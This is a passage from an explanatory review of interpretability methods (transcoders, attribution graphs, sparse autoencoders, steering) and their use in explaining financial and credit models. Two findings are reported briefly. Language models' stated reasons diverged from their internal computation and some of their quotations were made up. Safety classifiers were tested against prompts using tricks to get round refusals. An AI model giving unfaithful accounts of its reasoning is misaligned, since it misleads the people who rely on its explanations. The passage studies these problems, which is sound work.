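Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept tends to reappear as a separate feature in successive layers. In one of their comparisons, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter path is easier to follow, but it can leave out steps that the original network takes.

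A network with transcoders in place of its MLP layers approximates the original model. In the largest version for an 18-layer research model, its most likely next word matched the original's in half of the test cases. For each input they want to explain, researchers therefore add error terms equal to what the transcoders missed, and fix the attention patterns at the values they had on that input. The resulting network gives exactly the original output, and the direct links between its features are simple multiplications. But a lender would need a new network for every applicant because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, each one behaves like the original only on the input it was built for.

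The links form an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the input, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The link from one feature to another is

A = a × w

where *a* is the strength of the earlier feature and *w* is the weight of the connection. Suppose an earlier feature for "balance below zero" has strength 3 and a connection of 0.4 to "overdrawn after payday". It supplies 1.2 of the latter's strength of 2. If "salary received" supplies another 0.9 and an error term −0.1, the strength is fully accounted for. The analyst can trace "balance below zero" back in the same way until the path reaches particular payments.

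Most influence travels through several links. To measure it, the researchers make all link values positive and scale them so that the links into each node add up to 1. If *M* is the table of these scaled values, total influence is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where *I* is the identity matrix, *M* covers paths of one link, *M*² paths of two, and so on. The researchers then remove the nodes and links with little influence on the output, because even a short input can produce millions of links. Finally, they gather features with similar roles into groups by hand.

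*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", another on which "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin", and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

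The replacement test is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would be unlikely to name California's capital. A credit analyst could run a similar test by replacing "overdrawn after payday" with "balance positive after payday" and checking whether the score improves. However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the inputs they tried.

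### The strongest methods of 2026

Later researchers have kept the basic circuit-tracing design from March 2025 and worked on different weaknesses in it, so the best method depends on what an analyst needs.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a strong recent recipe for the MLP layers. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 36 layers. The transcoder allows exactly 360 active features per token across all layers and allocates them where they are most useful. Some middle layers, which are hard to reconstruct, get about 14, and the last layer gets fewer than one on average. The transcoder left 27.1% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a version of the 2025 recipe that used 452 features.

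The resulting graphs also improved, with the replacement score rising from 0.589 to 0.617. This score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the input entirely through features, without starting in an error term. So even with this recipe, more than a third of the influence comes from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

The largest gap in the original method was that it did not explain attention patterns. Researchers hold these patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose option B because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model had recognised the right year. The problem could be worse with bank transactions, where a payment often matters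 only in combination with an earlier one.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to fill the gap by explaining attention through the pairs of features that produce it. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University went further and replaced the attention layers too. It used Lorsa, which splits attention into separately understandable components (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers combined graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that let a user look up why a component connected two positions. The combined method is the most complete of these, but Neuronpedia so far supports it only for a fairly small model.

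A lender that trains its own network can also make it easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that removed most of the attention links in GPT-2, an early language model. Explaining 90% of the attention effects in a graph then took 16.1 times fewer links between positions.

Other researchers question whether the extra dictionary of features is needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own MLP neurons can describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on their measures, so the question is open. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also avoids replacement parts and uses the signals that direct attention to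 identify circuits in a single run of the model.

Most of these methods explain why a language model produced its next word, but a credit model returns a number. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) comes closer to what a lender needs because its graphs explain the value of a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that measures one concept. The invented risk score is also a weighted sum of activations.

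Anthropic released its tracing software for open-weight models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Training a transcoder still takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 3,800 hours on a high-end H100 chip for a language model with 9 billion parameters and about 210 hours for one with 2 billion, though transaction models are often smaller than either.

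### The explanation of one decision

When the score is not a simple weighted sum, the *Brain Scan* researchers use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature becomes slightly stronger. The contribution of feature *j* is

*c*ⱼ = Σₛ *z*ⱼₛ × *g*ⱼₛ

where *z* is its strength at position *s* in the input and *g* is the gradient there. A feature therefore counts only where it is both active and influential. The formula is an approximation, because the gradient may change as the feature becomes stronger. For the invented applicant, an analyst might produce the following table, with invented payments as the evidence.

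| Part of the score | Strength | Gradient | Contribution | Where the feature is most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn after payday | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Overdraft fees within three days of the March and April salaries |
| Gambling merchants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Eleven card payments to betting sites |
| Unexplained | – | – | 0.125 | – |
| Total | | | 1.625 | |

A validator would also want the attribution graph behind each row and the results of ablating the features.

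A feature's contribution, like a SHAP value, depends on what the feature is compared with. The table compares each feature with its complete absence. If the average approved applicant has overdrafts at strength 1.5 and gambling at 0.1, comparing the applicant with that average instead gives contributions of 0.25 for overdrafts and 0.45 for gambling, which reverses the order of the reasons.

The analyst makes other choices before producing the table, starting with which layer to examine. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular tokens, and those in late layers tend to promote particular outputs. In a credit model, an early layer might therefore have a feature for "payment to a betting site" and a late layer one for "likely to default", which is no use as a reason. A cross-layer transcoder covers all layers, but the analyst still has to decide which layers to test a feature in.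 Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a feature look as important as possible.

The number of features in the dictionary affects how specific they are. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling it reduced the unexplained variation by about 11%. But a larger dictionary also tends to split concepts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve sentences that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Similarly, a larger dictionary might split "gambling merchants" into "online casinos", contributing 0.3, and "sports betting", contributing 0.2.

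This split matters because the analyst also chooses a threshold and drops features that fall below it. If the table lists only contributions above 0.4, gambling appears with the smaller dictionary but not with the larger one, even though the applicant and the score are the same. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds for attribution graphs arbitrary, and they published graphs of one input at four settings. Completeness is the average share of each node's input that comes from features still in the graph, with more weight on influential nodes.

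| Share of influence kept (approximate) | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes far more easily than 236, but the smaller graph leaves out much more of the computation.

Labelling and grouping features require the most judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of the grouping, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so that the results could not influence them. A bank could do the same and keep a dated record. It would still have to check whether each feature responds to anything its label doesn't cover. If the "gambling merchants"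 feature also responds to prepaid card top-ups, it may be active for an applicant who has never placed a bet, and the table would then give a false reason for the score.

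## Experiments with internal features on financial tasks

Since 2024, researchers have tried these methods on a range of financial tasks, mostly with general-purpose language models and texts such as news stories and earnings calls. None of these experiments explains a lender's decision on a real application or compares internal features with SHAP on the same decisions. They do give validators evidence on narrower questions, such as whether a model's stated reasons match what happens inside it.

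### Searching GPT-2 for financial reasoning

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, credit Golgoon and colleagues (2024) with the first such study in finance. Golgoon's team examined attention patterns in GPT-2 small on the task of spotting possible fair lending violations in text. This task is useful to a compliance department, but it differs from deciding who gets a loan.

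At Barclays, Tatsat and Shater also began with GPT-2. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's last step, converting activations into word probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. Their prompt was "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely". "Fall" scored higher than "rise" in layers 0 to 4, but "rise" scored higher from layer 5, with the widest gap in layers 9 and 10. With a prompt about recession risk, the later layers favoured "fall" and "decline". The lens shows where in the network an answer forms, but not what produced it. A validator could tell from the outputs alone that GPT-2 distinguishes good earnings from a recession.

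Tatsat and Shater's second experiment used patching to look for the components that cause the model's answers. In patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run one component at a time, and records which copies restore the right answer. Across eight statements of textbook finance, attention heads in layers 8 and 10 helped most to restore the right answer, while two heads in layer 9 worked against it.

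The sample pair they print undermines this conclusion. The clean prompt links steady revenue growth to a stock price that "will likely increase". The corrupted prompt is identical except that it ends in "decrease". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations are the same in both runs up to the word "likely", where it predicts the answer, and copying them changes nothing. The activations differ only at the final word, where they encode the answer already in the prompt. Patching such a pair can find heads that carry this printed answer, but not heads that connect revenue to the share price. Finding those would require a corrupted prompt that changes the cause, for example to "revenue shrinks steadily", and stops before the answer. If Tatsat and Shater built the other pairs in the same way, a validator can learn nothing about financial reasoning from their map of influential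 heads.

### Flags for biased and invented text

For their other experiments, Tatsat and Shater used Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google for which sparse autoencoders already exist. In one experiment on bias in loan approval, they wrote biased sentences about sex, marital status and ethnicity and noted which internal features these sentences activated strongly. They then calculated what they call a bias ratio, the percentage of active features that are related to bias. Their system flags a text when this ratio passes a threshold.

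| Loan text, in paraphrase | Bias ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.405 | Flagged |
| Men of this age repay more responsibly than women | 0.395 | Flagged |
| Refused because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.364 | Flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score, approval recommended | 0.283 | Passed |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.250 | Passed |

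The ratios put the texts in the right order, but there are only five texts, and even the most neutral one has a ratio of a quarter. A larger problem is that Gemma did not decide any of these loans. The flag detects language about groups, and a human reader would notice "compared to females" without help. The score behind the Finnish refusal of 2015 penalised people for their sex and mother tongue, although the file contained no biased sentence. This kind of flag would have missed that bias, and it might stop a harmless note that mentions that an applicant is a single mother.

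A bank could apply the idea to decisions by having the model assess pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and checking whether the outcomes differ. If ablating the suspected features removed the difference, the bank would have evidence that the discrimination depended on them.

The experiment on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts, has a similar weakness. Tatsat and Shater measured how much of Gemma's total feature activation came from two finance-related features. When the share fell below 20%, the software looked up relevant documents and gave them to the model. Their example is a question about the deadline for Form 8-K, a notice that US companies file after important events. Gemma answered four business days both with and without the documents, so there was no hallucination to prevent. The documents only added detail and a citation.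 The measure also tracks whether a text is about finance, not whether it is true. A model that invented a filing deadline would probably still activate finance features strongly.

### Which topics drive a forecast

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, first released in August 2025 and revised in November 2026, comes closer to explaining an output. The researchers gave *Wall Street Journal* articles to Gemma-2-9B-IT, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, and asked whether each would raise or lower one of fourteen economic quantities. The model had to answer with a single letter, which gave the researchers a number to explain, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "increase" to the probability of "decrease". This number has the same form as the log odds in a credit scorecard.

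The researchers calculated each internal feature's contribution from its strength and gradient, then added up the contributions by topic. For forecasts of business investment, corporate finance accounted for 61% of the total. For the interest rate on highly rated corporate bonds, financial markets accounted for 31% and macroeconomics for 28%. The articles were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the question. These results are sensible, and a validator could make a similar table for a model that drafts loan memos. But the percentages cover only the topics the researchers listed, so a feature for the borrower's nationality could affect the answers without appearing in the table.

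The model's forecasts were of modest quality. Their correlation with professional forecasters' predictions was highest for business investment, at 0.59, and was −0.40 for the three-month Treasury bill rate. Accurately explaining why a weak model predicted "increase" has limited value, but the researchers were studying the model's reasoning and did not set out to beat the professionals.

Their comparison of the internal features with the model's own explanations is the most useful part for a bank. They asked the model to choose the relevant topics for each article and divide 100 points among them. Then, across all 46 topics, they compared each topic's average points with the average size of its internal contribution. The two partly agreed for some of the fourteen quantities, but for four the correlation was not statistically significant. A loan officer who asks a language model why it called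 a borrower risky may therefore get a list of topics that had little to do with the assessment.

When the model's self-reports disagree with the internal contributions, the comparison does not show which is wrong, because the internal contributions are approximations that depend on the labels. The self-reports also came from a longer prompt with a menu of topics, so the model was not doing quite the same task. Both the self-reports and the contributions are averages over months of news, whereas a refused applicant needs to know what happened in one case.

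### Steering a model's judgement

Several experiments changed the strength of a feature and measured the effect on a financial judgement. Tatsat and Shater asked the smaller Gemma-2B to rate news sentences about companies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Human annotators had rated the same sentences by what each implied for the company's financial health and ability to repay debt. Strengthening a feature that the researchers had labelled as credit risk raised the number of correct "very positive" ratings from 654 to 953. Most of the gain came from sentences that the model had rated "somewhat positive" before the change.

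This is the largest effect in the Barclays paper and the one closest to lending, but it needs a control. Gemma-2B tended not to use the top category, and steering it in another direction might also have corrected that. The researchers could have checked by strengthening random features to the same degree. Because steering alters the model, a better rating after steering does not explain why the model gave its original rating.

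*Brain Scan* compared steering with written instructions. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B-IT to choose between a share fund and US Treasuries, and made it more cautious either by strengthening one feature or by telling the model to be a certain percentage more risk-averse. Steering raised the probability of the safe choice gradually, while instructions raised it in jumps. The instructions also changed features for other topics, in one case by about half as much as they changed risk aversion.

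In a second test, the model chose between two equally risky projects, one with a net present value of $12 million and the other with $7 million. A cautious investor and a bold one should both take the first. The steered model always did, but when the model was instead given strong enough instructions to be risk-averse, it switched to the worse project. Banks can easily put a phrase such as "be conservative" into the prompt of a memo-writing system. A validator can use this test without access to the model's internals, by checking cases in which caution should make no difference.

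The steered feature's label is less certain. *Brain Scan* calls it risk aversion, but the public database Neuronpedia labels it "avoidance and caution in various contexts". The feature may make the model careful in general.

The researchers also used steering to correct an error. During the 2008 crisis, the model had forecast that Treasury bill rates would rise when they were falling. The model's written explanation was that investors would flee to safe assets and push rates up, which is wrong because higher demand for bills lowers their rates. When the researchers strengthened the feature for quantitative easing, the central bank's purchase of bonds, the model forecast a fall. But they had diagnosed the error from the written explanation, and the Treasury bill rate was one of the four quantities for which written explanations did not match internal contributions. They also knew in advance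 which way rates had gone, whereas a validator looking for unknown errors in a credit model would not know the right answer or have an obvious feature to try.

Steering also worked in a larger test of the model's optimism. The model classified 67.6% of about 2.1 million Reuters alerts from 2015 to 2024 as good news for the company concerned. Weakening a positive-sentiment feature gradually reduced this share to 58.4%, and the stocks the model still picked performed slightly better. Prompting the model to be less optimistic reduced the share to 0.2% or less. A bank that found its model too optimistic could use steering to make a small correction, but it would then have to validate the changed model.

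### Features as the inputs to a simpler model

A lender does not have to explain the language model's own answer. It can use the network only to turn text into internal features, and give those features to a logistic regression that makes the prediction. The regression has the form of a scorecard, with feature strengths where the input variables would be, so the contribution of feature *j* to the log odds is exactly

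*βⱼ* × *hⱼ*

where *h* is the feature's strength and *β* its weight. The analyst no longer needs gradients or an approximation to explain the last step.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* tested how this affects accuracy. The researchers used the Reuters alerts to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall, and formed a portfolio from the predictions. The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) of 3.67 with the network's ordinary activations as inputs, 5.22 with the 7,278 labelled features, and 3.84 with only the 50 most predictive features.

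| Inputs to the regression | Sharpe ratio | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | 3.67 | 50.90% |
| 10 labelled features | 3.44 | 50.92% |
| 50 labelled features | 3.84 | 51.14% |
| 7,278 labelled features | 5.22 | 51.45% |

So interpretable inputs don't necessarily predict worse. The features came from an earlier layer of the network than the ordinary activations, which came from the final layer, and this may explain some of the gain. A fund can profit over thousands of trades from being right 51.45% of the time, as in the right-hand column, but nobody would accept that rate as grounds for refusing someone a loan.

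Other researchers have used features similarly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-FiRE*, selected features from earnings calls, company filings and news to predict earnings surprises, and Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to measure the similarity between companies. Tatsat and Shater fed features from news headlines to a decision tree that predicted price movements. The tree's most important features included stock ticker symbols and place names. A validator should be suspicious of both, because a tree can use them to memorise which companies did well in the sample. The labels were useful here because they exposed a questionable basis for the prediction.

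With this design, a lender can read every weight before the model goes live and delete the features that don't belong in a credit decision. The lender would still have to check the labels and trace each active feature back to the applicant's file.

### From features to written reasons

*Sparse Reasoning Chains*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder to extract the concepts behind a language model's risk assessment of an earnings call. A generative model then turns those concepts into a narrative with supporting evidence. According to the abstract, the narratives are more faithful than the language model's own explanations and more coherent than a bare list of features. The abstract gives neither the measures nor the scores, so a validator could try the method but would have no figures to rely on.

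A study of clinical trials shows how such a score can work. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested explanations by deleting the passages they cited. If *f*(*x*) is the prediction for document *x* and *r* is the set of cited passages, then

comprehensiveness = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)|

sufficiency = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)|

If the citations are faithful, deleting the cited passages should change the prediction a lot, while keeping only those passages should change it little. In an invented example, a loan file has a predicted default risk of 0.40. Deleting the cited passages lowers the risk to 0.22, a difference of 0.18, and keeping only those passages gives 0.37, a difference of 0.03. The analyst repeats the test with random passages of the same length, since deleting any large part of a file may change the prediction.

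The researchers applied this to 250 trial protocols. To predict whether each trial would be completed, they used a weighted sum of internal features, which cited the passages behind its five largest contributions, and compared these citations with the written reasons of two language models. The citations from the internal features were more faithful than those of either language model. They were also all genuine quotations, whereas 16–19% of the language models' quotations could not be found in the protocol. Each method was explaining its own prediction, so the result favours the simpler predictor together with its explanation, but does not establish that internal features faithfully explain what the language models did.

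A written explanation can be wrong even when the features it describes are accurate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a system in which a language model writes up the output of standard explanation tools for credit risk. The researchers built the system as the literature recommends, but it failed a minimal faithfulness test. They note that readers prefer a written explanation to a table of numbers, which makes a wrong narrative more harmful than a wrong table. Their remedy is a second pass that checks the text against the numbers. *Sparse Reasoning Chains* also uses a language model for the last step, so a lender that adopted it would need the same check.

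### A perfect score that came from the labels

Roy and colleagues ran the most instructive experiment for validators, though they later took it back. They studied Mamba, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step while updating a running summary of it. They trained a six-layer version to predict share returns from daily data for fifty large US companies between 2004 and 2025. The data were numbers over time with no text, so this experiment is closer to testing a transaction model than the experiments with Gemma are.

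In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that the network's internal features could be used to tell perfectly whether the market was rising, falling or moving sideways, with an F1 score of 1.00. The F1 score combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. The researchers later traced the perfect score to two causes. Three of the network's input variables overlapped with the data used to define the market states, and the network had also been trained, as a side task, to name the state. When they removed both, the score dropped to 0.398. With only one of them, it was no higher than about 0.40, so the perfect score required both.

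| Source of the classification | F1, original market states | F1, independent market states |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features of the trained network | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Internal features of an untrained network | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Logistic regression on the input variables | 0.435 | 0.341 |

On the independent states, random guessing scored 0.315, so the trained network's features were barely better than chance. They were also no better than a simple regression that didn't use the network's internals.

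Ordinary checks had not caught the problem. The result had held up in periods outside the training data, including the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, because the same overlap existed in every period. An ablation test had also seemed to confirm the result. The researchers had picked the features most closely associated with falling markets and found that ablating them had a far larger effect in falling markets than in other market states. When they picked features without reference to market states, the difference disappeared.

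One small result did survive: a feature had a correlation of 0.79 with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's index of financial stress, although the index was not among the inputs. Roy and colleagues think the feature may simply reflect the volatility of share prices, which was an input. The network also had no skill at its main task, since its forecasts were slightly worse than always predicting the average return. There may have been little inside it to find, so the study is weak evidence about a credit model that does predict default.

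Its controls still apply directly to financial models, though. Suppose a bank finds an internal feature that matches "financial distress", which it has defined by missed payments and high card utilisation. If the model takes both as inputs, some feature will almost certainly match. A validator should ask for a measure of distress from outside the model's data, such as a later application for debt relief, and for the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy produces an equally good match, the match reflects the bank's data rather than anything the model learned.

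### The missing experiment on credit decisions

Two lines of recent work study models closer to those that lenders use. The first concerns tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. TabPFN is a transformer trained on large numbers of artificial tables. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes and a new case, it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. Unlike the small networks that lenders build for tabular data, TabPFN must infer from the table it is given how the columns relate to the outcome.

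*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports evidence of structured computation inside these models, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) investigates which components and layers cause which computations. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which researchers searched TabPFN for intermediate quantities, such as regression coefficients, and traced its computation to a few attention heads. In six tabular models, another team could read the prediction from early layers, and the later layers added little. That finding would help an analyst decide where in a model to look. But these studies examine how the architecture computes, and a lender would also have to deal with the fact that TabPFN's prediction for one applicant depends on the past cases in the table. A full explanation would therefore have to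 cover other people's records as well as the applicant's own.

The second line of research uses credit data but studies only the model's inputs and outputs. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) had a language model classify credit risk without any training examples, ran the boosted-tree program LightGBM on the same dataset, and applied SHAP to both. It also compared the language model's stated reasons with its SHAP values. This is nearly the comparison a regulator would want, but it doesn't use internal features.

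Tatsat and Shater promote these techniques as a way to help meet regulatory requirements, but they acknowledge that banks have not widely used them. They also concede that finding an important neuron or attention head does not always clarify how much a credit score affected the final decision. For that, they recommend combining internal methods with conventional ones that work from outside the model.

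A lender with a transaction model could settle the matter with an experiment. It would take a sample of refused applicants and derive two sets of reasons for each, one from SHAP values and one from internal features traced back to particular payments. It would then change the facts in each set and see which changes move the score more, as Blattner and Spiess did when they compared SHAP with LIME. Nubank and Revolut have the models and customer records to do this. An outside researcher would need both, and lenders rarely publish either.

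## How reliable internal features and circuits have proved

Until a lender runs such an experiment, a validator has to judge internal features by how they have performed in language models and toy networks. Researchers have tested whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, whether the method misses cases, whether a simpler method works as well, and whether the method reports something when there is nothing to find. Some results from early 2025 were bad enough that a leading laboratory cut back its work on SAEs. Later work has made a few of those results look less bad.

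### A second dictionary from the same network

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open-weight language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as one shared feature if its two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. At 0.7, the angle is about 46 degrees, and two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close. The SAEs shared only 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. SAEs with 131,000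 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. If a bank trained a single SAE on its transaction model and found no feature for applicants' religion, a second SAE might still have one.

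Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the features that disappear matter. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated for each feature

*p* = (number of other SAEs that contain a matching feature) / 95

They called a feature stable if *p* was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In their main setting, 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. Hiding unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers hid four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their being active less often. Many unstable features responded to fragments of spelling or punctuation. They also occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every SAE, so the SAEs seem to have divided one region in different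 ways. If transaction models behave similarly, it would be safer to report the combined contribution of a group of related features than that of any single feature.

This partly answers Paulo and Belrose. About 38% of the features were neither stable nor unstable, and the hiding test left them out. The test also measured average effects over a large body of text, and a feature with little effect on average could still determine one applicant's score.

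SAE design makes a large difference. The table compares four designs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with about 60 features active at a time. The first uses the penalty on feature strengths described earlier. Hierarchical TopK trains one SAE for several values of *k* at once, and JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold.

| Design | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
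|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAE designs that reconstruct activations most accurately have the least reproducible features, so a lender would have to choose between accuracy and reproducibility. More training data does not remove this trade-off, since the share of unstable features in TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an SAE can function well without having reproducible features.

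Gerasimov and colleagues also found a way to avoid the conflict. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary one, but producing it required training several others first.

All these experiments hold the network fixed. A lender also retrains the credit model, which changes the activations fed to the SAE, and neither team tested whether the same applicant would get the same reasons after retraining. SHAP rankings can change with retraining too.

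### Features that miss cases

A feature can look right in every example an analyst inspects and still be inactive where its concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with spelling, because everyone agrees on which words start with S. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. However, it was inactive on the word "short", even though the model could identify its first letter.

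A second feature, for the word "short" itself, represented "starts with S" instead, which the researchers call absorption. This feature had a small component of "starts with S" in its direction and was active strongly enough to supply about as much of that concept as the main feature usually did. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word, but the effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component.

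Absorption happens because the training objective penalises feature strengths. Suppose a general concept and a special case of it have directions at right angles, each of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features rebuild the activation with strengths that sum to 2, while one merged feature, pointing halfway between them, rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The merged feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty, and the general feature becomes inactive whenever the special case occurs. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in such a hierarchy, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active features.

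Payment data contains many hierarchies, such as individual merchants within merchant categories. If one large bookmaker has its own feature, the "gambling merchants" feature may be inactive for a customer who bets only there. An analyst who ablated the "gambling merchants" feature would see no change in the score and might wrongly conclude that gambling played no part. The same error would be worse in a check for discrimination, where a bank may want to treat an inactive feature as proof that the model ignored a protected characteristic.

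A feature can similarly miss a concept when the language changes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that identified English texts containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. In a country with two official languages, such as Finland, an explanation based on such a feature could be accurate for customers who use one language but incomplete for those who use the other.

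In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, otherwise pessimistic about SAEs, credited Matryoshka SAEs with substantially reducing absorption. These train a small dictionary nested inside larger ones, which gives general concepts their own features. Because card payments carry a merchant category code, a bank can also measure absorption directly by counting how many payments coded as gambling fail to activate the gambling feature.

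### Simple probes as competitors

If SAEs isolate the concepts a network uses, their features should help with a practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on classification. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and tried to answer it from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Some classifiers used SAE features. Others used the raw activations, including logistic regression, which is called a linear probe when used this way.

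The researchers imitated a practitioner who tries every method on validation data, keeps the best, and applies it to new data. When SAE classifiers were among the options, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce or one answer was rare, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

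One apparent success for SAE classifiers depended largely on the methods they were compared with. SAE classifiers that used only the last token of a text beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets, and their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use all the tokens. When the researchers gave the competing probes all the tokens too, the SAE classifiers' win rate fell to 8.7%.

Smith and colleagues reached a similar result on a task that matters to their employer, detecting users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, including unfamiliar tricks for getting round a model's refusals. A linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did much worse, and a combination of about twenty fitted the training data but did worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had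 expected the SAE features to do better there, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and other failures.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test what SAEs are for. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not produce a better classifier, and that a fairer test would let a person read the features and delete those the classifier should not use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large performance gap still suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because harmful intent is not a single concept inside the model or because the SAE was poor.

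Marks's argument is the stronger one when a lender needs an explanation. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of, and a successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model used it. But a bank with a specific worry, such as whether its model encodes applicants' ethnicity, should start with a probe, which is cheaper and more accurate.

SAEs did help find faults in data. The DeepMind team used a question-mark feature to notice that all the questions in its training set were harmless, so a classifier could have learned to look for questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, and a vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than a probe trained on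 the labels. Logistic regression could also find the bad labels, so an SAE was not necessary. Still, a feature not trained on past lending decisions has some appeal where those decisions were biased.

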